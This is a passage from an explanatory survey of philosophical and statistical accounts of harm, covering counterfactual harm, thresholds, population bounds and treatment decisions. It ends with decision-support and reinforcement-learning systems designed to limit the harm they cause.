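This answer depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. If the surgeon could have referred her to a hospital whose treatment would have left her at 0.6, the successful operation harmed her by 0.2. *Harm and causation* discusses a general form of this problem, which is that everyone is worse off than they would be in some imaginable world without ageing or disease. Northcott replies that context determines which alternatives are realistic. When the default is full health, H1 holds for every seriously ill patient, so a finding of harm depends entirely on H2 and the list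 of alternatives.

### The broken arm

In Shiffrin's case of the rescue that breaks Betty's arm, the answer depends on both the alternatives and the default. Let drowning have a utility of 0, a rescue with a broken arm 0.8, and a rescue without injury 1. Veronica's harm to Betty is then:

| Default | No gentler rescue was possible | A gentler rescue was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and uninjured (1) | 0 | 0.2 |
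| Safe with a broken arm (0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Drowning (0) | 0 | 0 |

The middle column assumes that the modeller holds nothing fixed. If the modeller held fixed that Betty did not drown, the column's first entry would rise to 0.2, as in the earlier, more detailed model.

Beckers and colleagues consider drowning a defensible default, but it rules out too many cases of harm. No outcome in this model is worse than drowning, so H1 can never hold. If Veronica got Betty ashore and then broke Betty's other arm out of spite, the definition would still not count this as harm. To count it, the modeller would have to raise the default once Betty was out of the water, and the definition contains no rule for doing so.

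Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a similar case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that a rescued person's broken arm was not genuinely harmful because the benefit of being rescued outweighed it. According to the notes, the rescued person should not demand compensation. This seems right if the rescuer had no better option. But if a careless rescuer ignores an easy way to avoid the injury, the injured person has a reasonable complaint, even though the benefit still outweighs the injury. Weighing the injury against the rescue therefore doesn't distinguish the two rescuers, but the top row of the table does.

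### Separate cut-offs for harm and benefit

In their later work, Beckers and colleagues replace the single default with an interval from d_h to d_b. Outcomes below d_h can be harms, outcomes above d_b can be benefits, and outcomes in between are neither. Their example is a child's birthday party at which guests are expected to bring a present worth $15 to $20. The formula for harm stays the same, with d_h as the default. The formula for benefit is its mirror image:

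max{0, u(o) − max(d_b, u(o′))}

If each guest could have brought nothing or anything up to $30, and the child's utility is the value of the present in dollars, the results are:

| Present | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 |
| $10 | 5 | 0 |
| $15 to $20 | 0 | 0 |
| $30 | 0 | 10 |

With an interval, benefit minus harm no longer always changes by the same amount as utility. Replacing a $10 present with a $30 one makes the child $20 better off, but removes 5 units of harm and adds 10 of benefit. The missing 5 is the width of the interval. Beckers and colleagues point out that standard cost-benefit analysis uses a single default for both harm and benefit, and suggest that this practice may need reconsidering. An interval suits etiquette, since a guest who spends $15 has done what the hosts expect, but it suits medicine less well, because two treatments could both fall inside the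 interval and still differ by years of life.

The interval doesn't solve the problem of the reimbursed theft. Richens and colleagues want to say that Alice harmed Bob and that Eve benefited him. For Alice's theft to count as a harm of K, d_h must be at least 1 + K. Bob would have had 1 − K dollars without Eve's gift, so for the gift to count as a benefit of K, d_b must be at most 1 − K. Then d_h, the lower end of the interval, would have to be above d_b, the upper end.

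### Non-comparative accounts

Some philosophers define harm by a standard of badness instead of a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, holds that we harm people if we cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death, which she treats as bad in themselves. As a more general standard, she suggests that a state is bad if it is worse in some way than the normal healthy state for a member of one's species.

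This standard is also a threshold, but it applies separately to each aspect of a person's condition. A billionaire with a broken arm falls below it, however good the rest of his life is. The theft of his car would not put him below it, but could still be harmful for another reason, because Harman's list gives only a sufficient condition for harming.

Harman accepts that a surgeon who saves a patient's life also harms her, since the operation causes pain and injury. The surgeon acts permissibly because the operation prevents a greater harm. Harman thinks this explains why surgery is a last resort.

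*Harm and causation* uses two people with dim vision to criticise Shiffrin's non-comparative account. One had normal sight until an accident, while the other was blind until a surgeon partly restored her sight. They are now in the same state, but most people would say that only the first was harmed. The default-utility definition gives this result if normal sight is the default, because the first person would have seen normally without the accident and the second would have been blind without the surgery.

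Hanser argues for absolute levels. Suppose you must cause either a well-off person or a much worse-off person to lose the same amount of well-being, and the loss would push only the second below an important threshold. It seems better to impose the loss on the well-off person. Northcott replies that, on a proper measure of well-being, the worse-off person's loss would be larger. One could also accept that the losses are equal and hold that the same loss matters more to someone who has less.

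The default-utility definition supports Hanser's choice, but it doesn't count losses of utility above the default. If the default is 0.5, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 is no harm, and a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 is a harm of only 0.05, although each person loses 0.1.

### People who would not otherwise have existed

Philosophers have turned to thresholds mainly because of the non-identity problem. In one of Harman's cases, a woman has a temporary condition that will make her child blind if she conceives now. If she waits three months, she will have a different child who can see. The blind child has a life worth living and would not have existed if she had waited, so conceiving now does not make that child worse off. Harman concludes that conceiving now still harms the child, because it causes the blindness. She argues that the good things in the child's life can't justify the harm, since waiting would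 have given similar benefits to another child.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a threshold account for such cases. An action harms a person only if it meets three conditions:

- It causes her to exist below the threshold, or causes her to be below it if she already exists.
- She would not be in that state if the agent had not acted towards her at all.
- If the agent could not avoid causing such harm, he failed to minimise it.

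These conditions replace the comparison with a threshold, so none of them requires judging whether she would have been better off never existing. The default-utility definition lacks this advantage because Beckers and colleagues add a threshold but keep the comparison, and H2 still requires an alternative outcome that is better for the same person.

The encyclopedia also proposes a disjunctive account, on which meeting either the threshold conditions or a comparative condition is enough. The four approaches give different answers:

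| Case | Comparison alone | Threshold alone | Both required | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief robs a lottery winner | harm | no harm | no harm | harm |
| Successful surgery buys time | no harm | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Parents conceive a child who will live below the threshold | no harm | harm | no harm | harm |

The "both required" column assumes an ordinary default for the lottery winner and a model that does not hold the child's birth fixed. The surgeon does no harm under the threshold account because the patient would have been below the threshold anyway.

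The disjunctive account also fits the law of compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* point out that when a loss leaves the victim above the threshold, the comparative notion provides the standard for compensation. The owner of the convertible can therefore claim its value even though he is still rich.

Philosophers disagree about how high the threshold should be. Williams and Harris (2014), in *On threshold harms in non-identity cases*, argue that the interests of those we might create give us reasons not to bring about lives that philosophers often describe as "less than worth living". Mill required "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence". Harman's species standard is higher. Everyone falls below it at some point, so by that standard even ordinary procreation harms the child, though Harman thinks the benefits justify it.

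Parfit's example of two medical programmes raises a difficulty for the disjunctive account. One programme tests pregnant women and treats the fetus for a rare condition. The other tests women before they conceive and asks carriers to delay pregnancy until treatment has removed the condition. Each would prevent the same disability in the same number of children, but there is money for only one. Parfit held that it makes no moral difference which one we cancel. But cancelling the pregnancy tests makes particular children worse off and also leaves them below the threshold, whereas cancelling the other programme only causes different children to exist below it. If meeting both conditions makes the objection to cancelling stronger, then, contrary to Parfit's view, we have more reason to fund the pregnancy tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether meeting both does strengthen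 the objection.

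## Measuring and ranking harm across a population

A government choosing between policies such as Parfit's two medical programmes has to compare harm across many people. The simplest measure is the share of people who end up worse off than they would have been under the alternative. Nobody can observe this share directly, because no one lives through both policies.

### Bounds on the share harmed

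Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, discuss a trial in which 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% recover without it. Let B be the share of patients who recover only with the treatment, so that it benefits them. Let H be the share who recover only without it, so that it harms them, and R the share who recover either way. The trial gives two equations:

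B + R = 0.49

H + R = 0.21

Subtracting one from the other gives B − H = 0.28, but two equations can't determine three unknowns. If everyone who recovers untreated would also recover with treatment, R is 0.21, H is 0 and B is 0.28. If none of them would, R is 0, H is 0.21 and B is 0.49. The treatment therefore harms somewhere between none and 21% of patients. In general, if a share p recovers with treatment and a share q without it, the bounds are:

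max{0, q − p} ≤ H ≤ min{q, 1 − p}

The upper bound holds because everyone harmed must both recover without the treatment and fail to recover with it.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, tightens these bounds by using what is known about each person. His opening example is a company that tests a new version of its website and finds that half of users click on either version. The change may affect nobody, or it may win over half of the users and put off the other half, so the share harmed is between 0 and 50%. But suppose that half of the users are newcomers and half are regulars, with these invented click rates:

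| | Old version | New version | Smallest possible share harmed | Largest possible share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 10% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Regulars | 90% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| All users | 50% | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The bottom row averages the bounds for the two groups, and the range shrinks from 50 percentage points to 10. Kallus proves that no method can get a narrower range from the same data. The range narrows to a single value only if, for almost every kind of person, one of the options has a certain outcome.

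He applied the method to a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. If the analysis ignores personal information, the data are consistent with this change harming nobody. Once that information is included, the lower bound on the share harmed is above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have found work only with private counselling. The same is true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

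A lower bound is above zero only when a recognisable group, such as the regulars in the table, does worse on average. The company could keep the old version for that group. Kallus shows that once every group has the option that is better for it on average, the lower bound on the share of people given the wrong option is zero. Data of this kind then cannot prove that anyone is worse off than they would be under the other option, though they can seldom rule it out.

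### Whether doctors should give harm extra weight

Statisticians disagree about whether doctors should care about H at all, or only about the difference B − H, which a trial can measure. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that H matters separately. They combine the trial above with records of what happened when patients chose for themselves. The trial results are the same for both sexes, but the records differ:

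| Share of all patients of that sex | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug and recovered | 19% | 49% |
| Chose the drug and died | 51% | 21% |
| Refused the drug and recovered | 21% | 21% |
| Refused the drug and died | 9% | 9% |

In the trial, 49% of men recovered on the drug. When men could choose, 49% of all men chose the drug and recovered, so men who would choose it account for all the recoveries on the drug in the trial, and men who would refuse it never recover on it. By the same reasoning, men who would choose the drug never recover without it. The drug would harm the 21% of men who refuse it and recover, and it benefits the 49% who choose it and recover. Similar arithmetic for women gives a harm of zero and a benefit of 28%.

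A doctor who sees only the trial's two recovery rates can't distinguish a drug that harms no one from one that kills a fifth of the men who take it, which is a strong argument for looking beyond the trial.

Dawid and Senn reply that the counterfactual approach is "dangerously misguided" and that giving harm extra weight leads to more deaths. Suppose a doctor treats men only if the benefit is more than three times the harm. Since 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21, he treats none of them. As a result, 21% recover instead of 49%, so 280 more men die out of every thousand. No rule based on the same information about patients can save more people than choosing the treatment with the higher recovery rate, so Dawid and Senn find it hard to see any other rule as ethical.

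They also point out that a doctor who has such records would do better to ask the patient what he wants. If the men who want the drug get it and the others don't, 70% recover. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove more generally that trial data and patient records together establish a positive H exactly when they also show that the treatment lowers average survival among either the patients who would choose it or those who would refuse it. A doctor can therefore detect the harm by comparing averages, without considering what would have happened to any individual.

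The theorem covers only harm that the data establish. The harsh drug in the earlier example raises average survival, so neither method detects its harm from a trial alone. The theorem also does not determine how much weight to give a harm that both methods detect.

Combining the records with the trial requires the same kinds of patients in both, with the same preferences about treatment. Dawid and Senn doubt this would hold in practice. They cite an arthritis study called TARGET, in which patients taking the same drug had different outcomes in the study's two halves, even though the halves had nearly identical designs.

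Another objection, raised by Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, is that nobody can check a policy based on H, or compare two such policies, by looking at results, because patients almost never learn which type they are, even afterwards. They also doubt that "first, do no harm" refers to H. If two treatments have equal survival rates, doctors usually accept either as proper care, although each may kill some patients whom the other would have saved. Sarvet and Stensrud do not endorse either approach, but they warn policymakers that giving harm extra weight will generally lead to more deaths.

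Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil make a similar objection with a game of Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. If a player's outcomes with the two guns are independent, switching to the safer gun saves 6/42 of players and kills 5/42 who would have survived with the other gun. A rule that gives a life saved half the weight of a life lost scores the switch at 3/42 − 5/42, which is negative, so following the rule means choosing the deadlier gun.

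Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply with a courtroom example that uses the same numbers. A judge can release people before trial or demand cash bail. With release, 5/6 are not rearrested, and with bail 6/7 are not. Bail prevents a rearrest in 6/42 of cases and causes one in 5/42. Giving more weight to the harm seems reasonable here, because the state would be imposing it on people who would not otherwise have been rearrested. The extra weight therefore has to come from something about the situation, such as the state's responsibility for what it does to people. A player choosing between two guns has no such reason to favour either.

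Beckers and colleagues read Mueller and Pearl as suggesting that a doctor should treat only if B > (1 + λ)H, where λ is the harm-aversion parameter from Richens and colleagues and the default is no treatment. They show that the rule Dawid and Senn defend, which is to choose the option with the higher recovery rate, is the special case of zero harm aversion (λ = 0), where the condition becomes B > H.

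A practical advantage of λ = 0 is that the doctor doesn't need to know H. In the trial, B − H = 0.28, so the rule is to treat if 0.28 > λH, and at λ = 0 the H term disappears. Because H is at most 0.21, the trial still settles the decision for any λ below 4/3. Above that, the decision depends on where H falls within its range, and a doctor needs either more information or a policy for acting without it, such as assuming the worst. Koch and colleagues cite a more general result. When there are two treatments, a trial can always determine the expected value of a utility function only if that function ranks the treatments as some ordinary utility function would, meaning one that ignores what would have happened otherwise.

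### Three tuberculosis treatments in a circle

So far each patient has either recovered or died, so every harm has been the same size. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe what can go wrong when there are more outcomes and more treatments. Their invented patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and use the rank as the utility:

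| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | death (1), for 1/6 of patients | infection stays latent (4), for 5/6 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | extensively drug-resistant infection (2), for 1/2 | cure with side effects (5), for 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | multidrug-resistant infection (3), for 5/6 | cure without side effects (6), for 1/6 | 3.5 |

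A doctor compares the treatments two at a time and switches to the new one if it leaves at least as many patients better off as worse off. Strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than no treatment, so she switches. Weak antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off than strong ones, so she switches again. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment, so under her rule she switches back to no treatment and the cycle repeats.

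This does not result from the doctor's ignorance. Sawant and Stensrud give a full list of patient types that fits all the trials. (One outcome in the published list contradicts the trial results. This table corrects it.)

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In this population, exactly 2/3 of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, 2/3 do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and 2/3 do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. The ranking stays circular even if the doctor gives each harmed patient up to twice the weight of a patient who benefits.

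The example is a counterexample to rules that count how many people an action harms. Such rules give equal weight to a patient who escapes death and one who avoids nausea. It also changes the standard of comparison, from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Neither of the two main formal definitions both counts people and changes the standard in this way. The default-action definition measures the size of each loss. In this population, each treatment has an expected harm of 2/3 of a point and an equal expected benefit compared with either of the others, so no switch is an improvement. The default-utility definition compares all three treatments at once. If the default is 6 and nothing else is held fixed, each has an expected harm of 1, so they tie.

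Sawant and Stensrud recommend expected utility, which cannot produce a circular ranking because it gives each treatment a single number. But the ranking depends on the utilities chosen for the outcomes. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 for the six outcomes, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. Death is the worst outcome and a cure without side effects the best on both scales, but the doctor still has to decide how much worse a resistant infection is than a latent one.

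### Whether a harm penalty can produce a circle

If the harm-penalized utility uses the same default in every comparison, each treatment again has a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular. If the default is to leave patients untreated, that option scores 3.5 and each antibiotic scores 3.5 − 0.67λ.

The ranking of treatments can be circular if the default changes between comparisons. Suppose the default is no treatment when compared with strong antibiotics, strong antibiotics when compared with weak ones, and weak antibiotics when compared with no treatment. All three options have the same expected utility and only the default has no harm, so the default wins each comparison for any positive λ. No treatment therefore beats strong antibiotics, strong antibiotics beat weak ones, and weak antibiotics beat no treatment.

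However, this circle can't make a doctor cycle endlessly through treatments, as the head count did. If the default is always the treatment in current use, she switches only when the gain in expected utility is greater than λ times the expected harm. Every switch therefore raises expected utility, so she can never return to a treatment she has left. Instead she gets stuck, so a hospital that starts with weak antibiotics keeps using them and one that starts by treating nobody continues to do so, even though both have the same patients and the same harm aversion.

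Measuring each option against the other removes this bias towards current practice and avoids circles, but harm aversion then no longer affects the choice. Averaged over patients, the difference between the two scores is (1 + λ) times the difference in expected utility. Koch and colleagues give a more general condition. If a rule treats the two options in each comparison alike, it avoids circles in every population only when it ranks options by an ordinary expected utility. A penalty proportional to the loss meets this condition, but a head count with three or more possible outcomes does not.

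Koch and colleagues argue that the tuberculosis circle does not make counterfactual preferences incoherent, because each comparison poses a different choice. A doctor choosing among three treatments should score all three together, based on what each would do for each patient. The scores then always form an order, but if one treatment is withdrawn and the doctor recalculates, her preference between the other two may reverse. A fixed default avoids both the circle and the reversal, but someone has to choose it.

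### Adding up harm to different people

A policy can also harm some people to help others. Beckers and colleagues use a standard example in which Billy, who is healthy, walks past a hospital where five patients will die without organ transplants. Killing Billy for his organs would save all five, so a hospital that maximised total utility would do it.

Beckers and colleagues argue that minimising harm gives the right answer if the default is for everyone to remain in their current state of health, because taking Billy's organs would then harm him and leaving him alone would harm no one. But if the hospital leaves Billy alone, the patients die, which is worse than their current state. Suppose a healthy life is worth 1, a life with organ failure 0.5 and death 0. The default is then 1 for Billy and 0.5 for each patient. Taking the organs causes a harm of 1, and not taking them causes a harm of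 0.5 to each of five patients, or 2.5 in total, so minimising total harm still requires killing Billy.

To get the intended answer, the modeller has to set the patients' default at death. But then a hospital that had five spare organs in storage and refused to use them would do no harm either.

If the default is not to operate, the default-action definition avoids this problem, because leaving Billy alone then harms no one. But the harm-penalized utility also includes the benefit to the patients. If being saved is worth 1 to each of the five patients, killing Billy has a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1, so the hospital spares him only if λ is above 4. With ten patients, λ would have to be above 9.

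Norcross has a puzzle about adding up small harms, which Beckers and colleagues retell. It compares three events:

- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people have moderate headaches.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Most people consider the death worse than any number of headaches. The headaches seem worse than the risk, since people with headaches will accept a risk of about that size by driving to a pharmacy. But if a poisonous gas exposed everyone in a city to the same risk, about five people would be expected to die. This would seem worse than a single death, so the three judgements form a circle.

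Adding up expected harm rules out circular rankings, so at least one of the judgements that form the circle must be rejected. If relieving a headache is worth a one-in-a-million risk of death, then five million headaches are at least as bad as five expected deaths, and so worse than one death.

#### Weighting the probabilities

Beckers and colleagues instead keep all three judgements by changing how probabilities count. They pass the probability of each possible situation u through a weighting function w before adding up the harm:

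weighted expected harm = Σ w(P(u)) × harm in u

People tend to treat familiar risks, such as driving, as zero and to exaggerate new and frightening ones, such as a gas leak. The weighted harm is therefore much lower in the pharmacy case than in the gas case, even though the risk is the same. On this analysis, the two cases are different events, so the ranking is not circular.

This describes how people judge risks, but it is a poor guide for a regulator. Both cases have the same expected number of deaths, so a policy that gives the driving risk zero weight ignores five deaths. Beckers and colleagues themselves cite research on the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans drove instead of flying and more people died as a result. They suggest that people may have good reason to accept more risk from activities they value as part of normal life. But one can count the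 value of driving as a benefit without treating its risks as smaller.

They apply the same weighting to driverless cars. In their example, the risk of a fatal crash is one in a million per trip at the speed limit and half that at a speed 20% lower, yet most people prefer the faster car. Giving such small probabilities a weight of zero fits this preference. But if a manufacturer's cars make two billion trips, the faster speed leads to about a thousand more deaths, and the weighted harm of each trip would include none of them.

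The formula's result also depends on how finely the model divides the possibilities. Suppose a drug kills patients who have any of a thousand rare gene variants, each found in one person in a million. If the model lists every variant as a separate situation and w maps a probability of one in a million to zero, the drug has no weighted harm. If the model instead groups the variants into a single situation, "carries a dangerous variant", the probability is one in a thousand and the deaths may count.

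#### Penalising harm to a group

It seems worse to single out one victim than to spread the same expected harm over everybody, but weighting does not capture this concern. A function that exaggerates small probabilities makes spreading the harm count as worse. If each of a thousand people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, exaggerating each chance makes the total greater than 1, while certain harm to one person still counts as 1.

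Beckers and colleagues therefore sketch a separate penalty. The modeller lists in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. These could be ethnic groups, the residents of a neighbourhood, or, to protect Billy, all groups of up to five people. If the average harm to any listed group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than β, the policy's total harm goes up by a fixed amount α.

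With a large enough α, the hospital does not kill Billy. But the calculation uses the harm each person can expect before anyone knows who will suffer it. If the hospital drew a name at random from a city of a million people, everyone would have the same one-in-a-million chance of being killed, so no group's expected harm would stand out and the penalty would not apply. The hospital would still kill a healthy person for his organs.

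A modeller can also avoid the penalty by harming more people. Suppose a policy causes a harm of 0.5 to each of 10 people in a population of 100 and none to the rest. The group's average exceeds the population's by 0.45, which triggers the penalty if β is 0.4. If the policy also causes a harm of 0.1 to each of the other 90 people, the gap falls to 0.36 and the penalty disappears. This second policy is worse for 90 people and better for no one, and it raises total harm from 5 to 14, but the formula ranks it as the better policy if α is greater than 9.

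## Decision systems designed to limit counterfactual harm

A program that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis can mislead her in a case she would have got right alone. Since 2024 several groups have designed systems that keep such errors below a limit or penalise them. Most of them use the unaided human as the default for comparison.

### Narrowing an expert's choices

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies programs that give an expert a short list of answers, called a prediction set, and require her to choose from it. The list helps if it removes wrong answers that would have tempted her. If it omits the right answer, she must answer wrongly, even if she would have answered correctly without the list.

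The program uses a trained classifier to score every possible answer between 0 and 1. It then lists the top answer and any other answer that scores at least 1 − t, where the designer chooses t. At t = 0 the list has one entry, so the expert can only repeat the classifier's answer. At t = 1 the list contains every answer, so she chooses as she would without the program.

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and harm is the score lost by using the list instead of working alone. Straitouri and colleagues reverse the default-action definition by treating the expert working alone as the actual case and her answer with the list as the counterfactual. They argue that this is more practical because a designer can estimate the harm before anyone uses the program. But both versions give the same average harm, which is the share of cases the expert would get right alone and wrong with the list.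 The practical advantage therefore comes from an assumption about how people use lists rather than from the reversal.

The assumption is that removing wrong answers from a list that contains the right one never causes an expert who would have chosen correctly to choose wrongly. Under this assumption, harm occurs only when the list omits the right answer and the expert would have chosen it without the list. A designer can check for this using answers that experts gave without the program. No experiment can test the assumption itself, because nobody can face the same case for the first time with two different lists.

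A weaker version says only that removing wrong answers does not lower experts' average accuracy. Experiments can test that, but it yields a range instead of a single figure. Suppose the results for 100 images (invented here) are:

| | List includes the right answer | List omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert is right alone | 74 | 3 |
| Expert is wrong alone | 18 | 5 |

The harm is 3% under the stronger assumption and between 3% and 21% under the weaker one. The range is wide because experts with the list may still make up to 18 errors on the 92 images in the first column, and all of these could be on images they would have got right alone. Straitouri and colleagues often found a wide range in their data too.

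To keep harm within a limit α, the designer collects solo answers for n cases and counts, for each value of t, the number k in which the list would have caused harm. A value of t is acceptable if (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With a limit of 1%, a designer with 99 cases can accept a value of t only if it would have caused no harm in any of them, while one with 999 cases can accept a value that would have caused harm in up to nine. If the stronger assumption holds and new cases resemble the old ones, the smallest acceptable t keeps the average rate of harm within the limit. The rate for a demographic group could still be higher.

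Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. They used 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone and 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who chose from lists. On the noisiest images in the tests, people working alone were right 77% of the time, and the five classifiers were right between 69% and 85% of the time. Every value of t below 1 caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm. On clearer images, which people working alone got right at least 86% of the time, there was almost no trade-off between accuracy and limiting harm.

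A system can meet a limit on harm by listing all 16 answers, but that list is useless. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) therefore adds a second requirement. The human first proposes a set of answers, and the AI revises it. If the human's set contains the right answer, the AI must nearly always keep it, and if it doesn't, the AI must usually add it. The AI aims for the smallest sets that meet both requirements. Because the human's set is recorded before the AI revises it, anyone who later learns the right answer can check whether the AI removed it. This avoids the untestable assumption, provided that people propose the same set they would have settled on without an AI.

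*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the scheme to longer exchanges, where that condition fails. Each set the AI returns can influence what the human proposes next, so the latest proposal no longer shows what the human would have thought alone. In the extended scheme, the user defines harm in terms of the history of the exchange. If an expert has the right answer in the first round, drops it in the second because of the AI's suggestions, and never returns to it, the user has to decide which round to compare the result with.

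### Harm over a course of treatment

In reinforcement learning, software learns which action to take in each situation to maximise its total reward over time. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) adds a penalty for harm at every step. Its example has four invented patients who each receive surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and halves the rate of harm.

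The default, which they call the reference action, is usually a single action fixed in advance, such as the least aggressive treatment. For a patient in state x, the harm rate of action a compared with default a′ is:

HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

The software then maximises Y − β × HR, where Y is the outcome at each step and β sets the weight of the penalty. Li and colleagues also define a version based on the size of the loss, which matches expected harm as Richens and colleagues define it if the outcome is the utility. Their main results use the harm rate, HR, which counts a slight loss and a disastrous one equally.

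Medical records contain only one outcome per patient at each step, so they do not determine the harm rate. Li and colleagues fill the gap by assuming a correlation, ρ, between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. With normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is Φ(−m/s), where m is the average advantage of the action over the default and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them. Suppose a treatment is better than the default by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each have a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate then depends heavily on ρ:

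| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 31% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

All four rows fit the same records. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusions change.

Once the software has estimated the harm rates, it subtracts the penalty from each recorded outcome and applies an ordinary learning algorithm to the adjusted data. Li and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned policy comes close to the best policy for the penalised objective, in both outcome and harm. The proof assumes that the estimated harm rates approach the true ones, which requires the right ρ. The result also limits only the difference in harm between the learned policy and that best policy, which may itself harm many people if β is small.

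They tested the method on HIV treatment. Although they describe the data as real-world, the records belong to 8,916 synthetic patients, each followed for 60 months. The software could choose among four groups of drug combinations, one of which was the default. With ρ = 0, the estimates were:

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| No penalty for harm | 6.06 | 27% |
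| Penalty with β = 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| Penalty with β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

The smaller penalty cut the estimated harm rate by more than half and the outcome by 12%. But the harm rates in the last column were calculated with the same kind of formula as the penalty, not observed, so an error in the assumed correlation would not show up in them. In the published table, the harm rates for the first two policies also stay the same at ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1. The formula implies that they should change with ρ, so they are very unlikely to be right for all three values.

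The harm rate also compares outcomes only at the current step. It therefore counts a drug as harmful if the drug makes a patient feel worse this month but much better for the next five years. A drug that matches the default this month but causes resistance later gets no harm penalty, although the worse outcomes in later months still count against it. At each step, the comparison starts from the patient's present state, even if an earlier treatment caused that state. Penalties for side effects have the same weakness when they reset their baseline at every step.

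### Inferring an AI's own estimate of harm

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can learn about the harm that an AI system itself expects to cause. They assume that the system chooses whatever maximises expected utility under its internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each action in the environment where people have observed the system. The observer sees the actions and their results but not the model.

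Their "counterfactual harm gap" is the default-action definition calculated with the system's own model, for outcomes that are either a success (1) or a failure (0). Let p be the success rate of the action and q that of the default. Their Theorem 6 states that the harm gap lies between max{0, p + q − 1} and min{p, q}, but these are the bounds on the chance that both actions succeed. If both always succeed, there is no harm, yet the stated lower bound is 1. The proof correctly defines harm as the chance that the default would succeed and the action would fail, which lies between max{0, q − p} and min{q, 1 − p}. A trial gives the same bounds on the share of patients a treatment harms. For the harsh drug, with no treatment as the default, the correct bounds are 0 and 20%. The published formula gives 30% to 50%, which excludes the 10% that Richens and colleagues calculated.

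The corrected result is still useful when an action rarely fails. If a system correctly predicts that an action will succeed 99% of the time, the action will harm at most 1% of people on average.

If a system maximises expected utility, its choices reveal no more about its estimate of harm than the success rates do, because harm does not affect those choices. But if a harm-averse system consistently chose the gentle drug over the harsh one, although both save 80% of patients, an observer could infer that its model assigns more harm to the harsh one.

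### Errors that an AI introduces

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, consider an organisation deciding whether to use an AI. They begin with the robotaxi company Cruise. In September 2023 a study found that its cars in San Francisco had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California withdrew the company's licence. Lehner and Yeo attribute the reaction to the fact that a human driver would not have made this mistake.

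They sort each case by the truth, the decision made with the AI and the decision the human would have made alone. Their main example is cancer screening, with invented figures throughout. For every 1,000 patients, the AI changes the diagnosis as follows:

| Effect of the AI | Patients | Chance that anyone finds out | Value to the clinic if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a cancer the clinician would have missed | 25 | 1% | 5 |
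| Causes the clinician to miss a cancer | 10 | 80% | −30 |
| Prevents a false alarm | 90 | 1% | 5 |
| Causes a false alarm | 70 | 10% | −2 |

The AI reduces missed cancers from 55 to 40 and false alarms from 180 to 160. Counting only the diagnoses, it raises expected utility per patient from 0.18 to 0.40. But the clinic also has to consider lawsuits and publicity. Multiplying the three numbers in each row, adding the results and dividing by 1,000 gives their effect, which is −0.248 per patient. This lowers the clinic's expected utility with the AI to 0.152, slightly less than the 0.18 without it.

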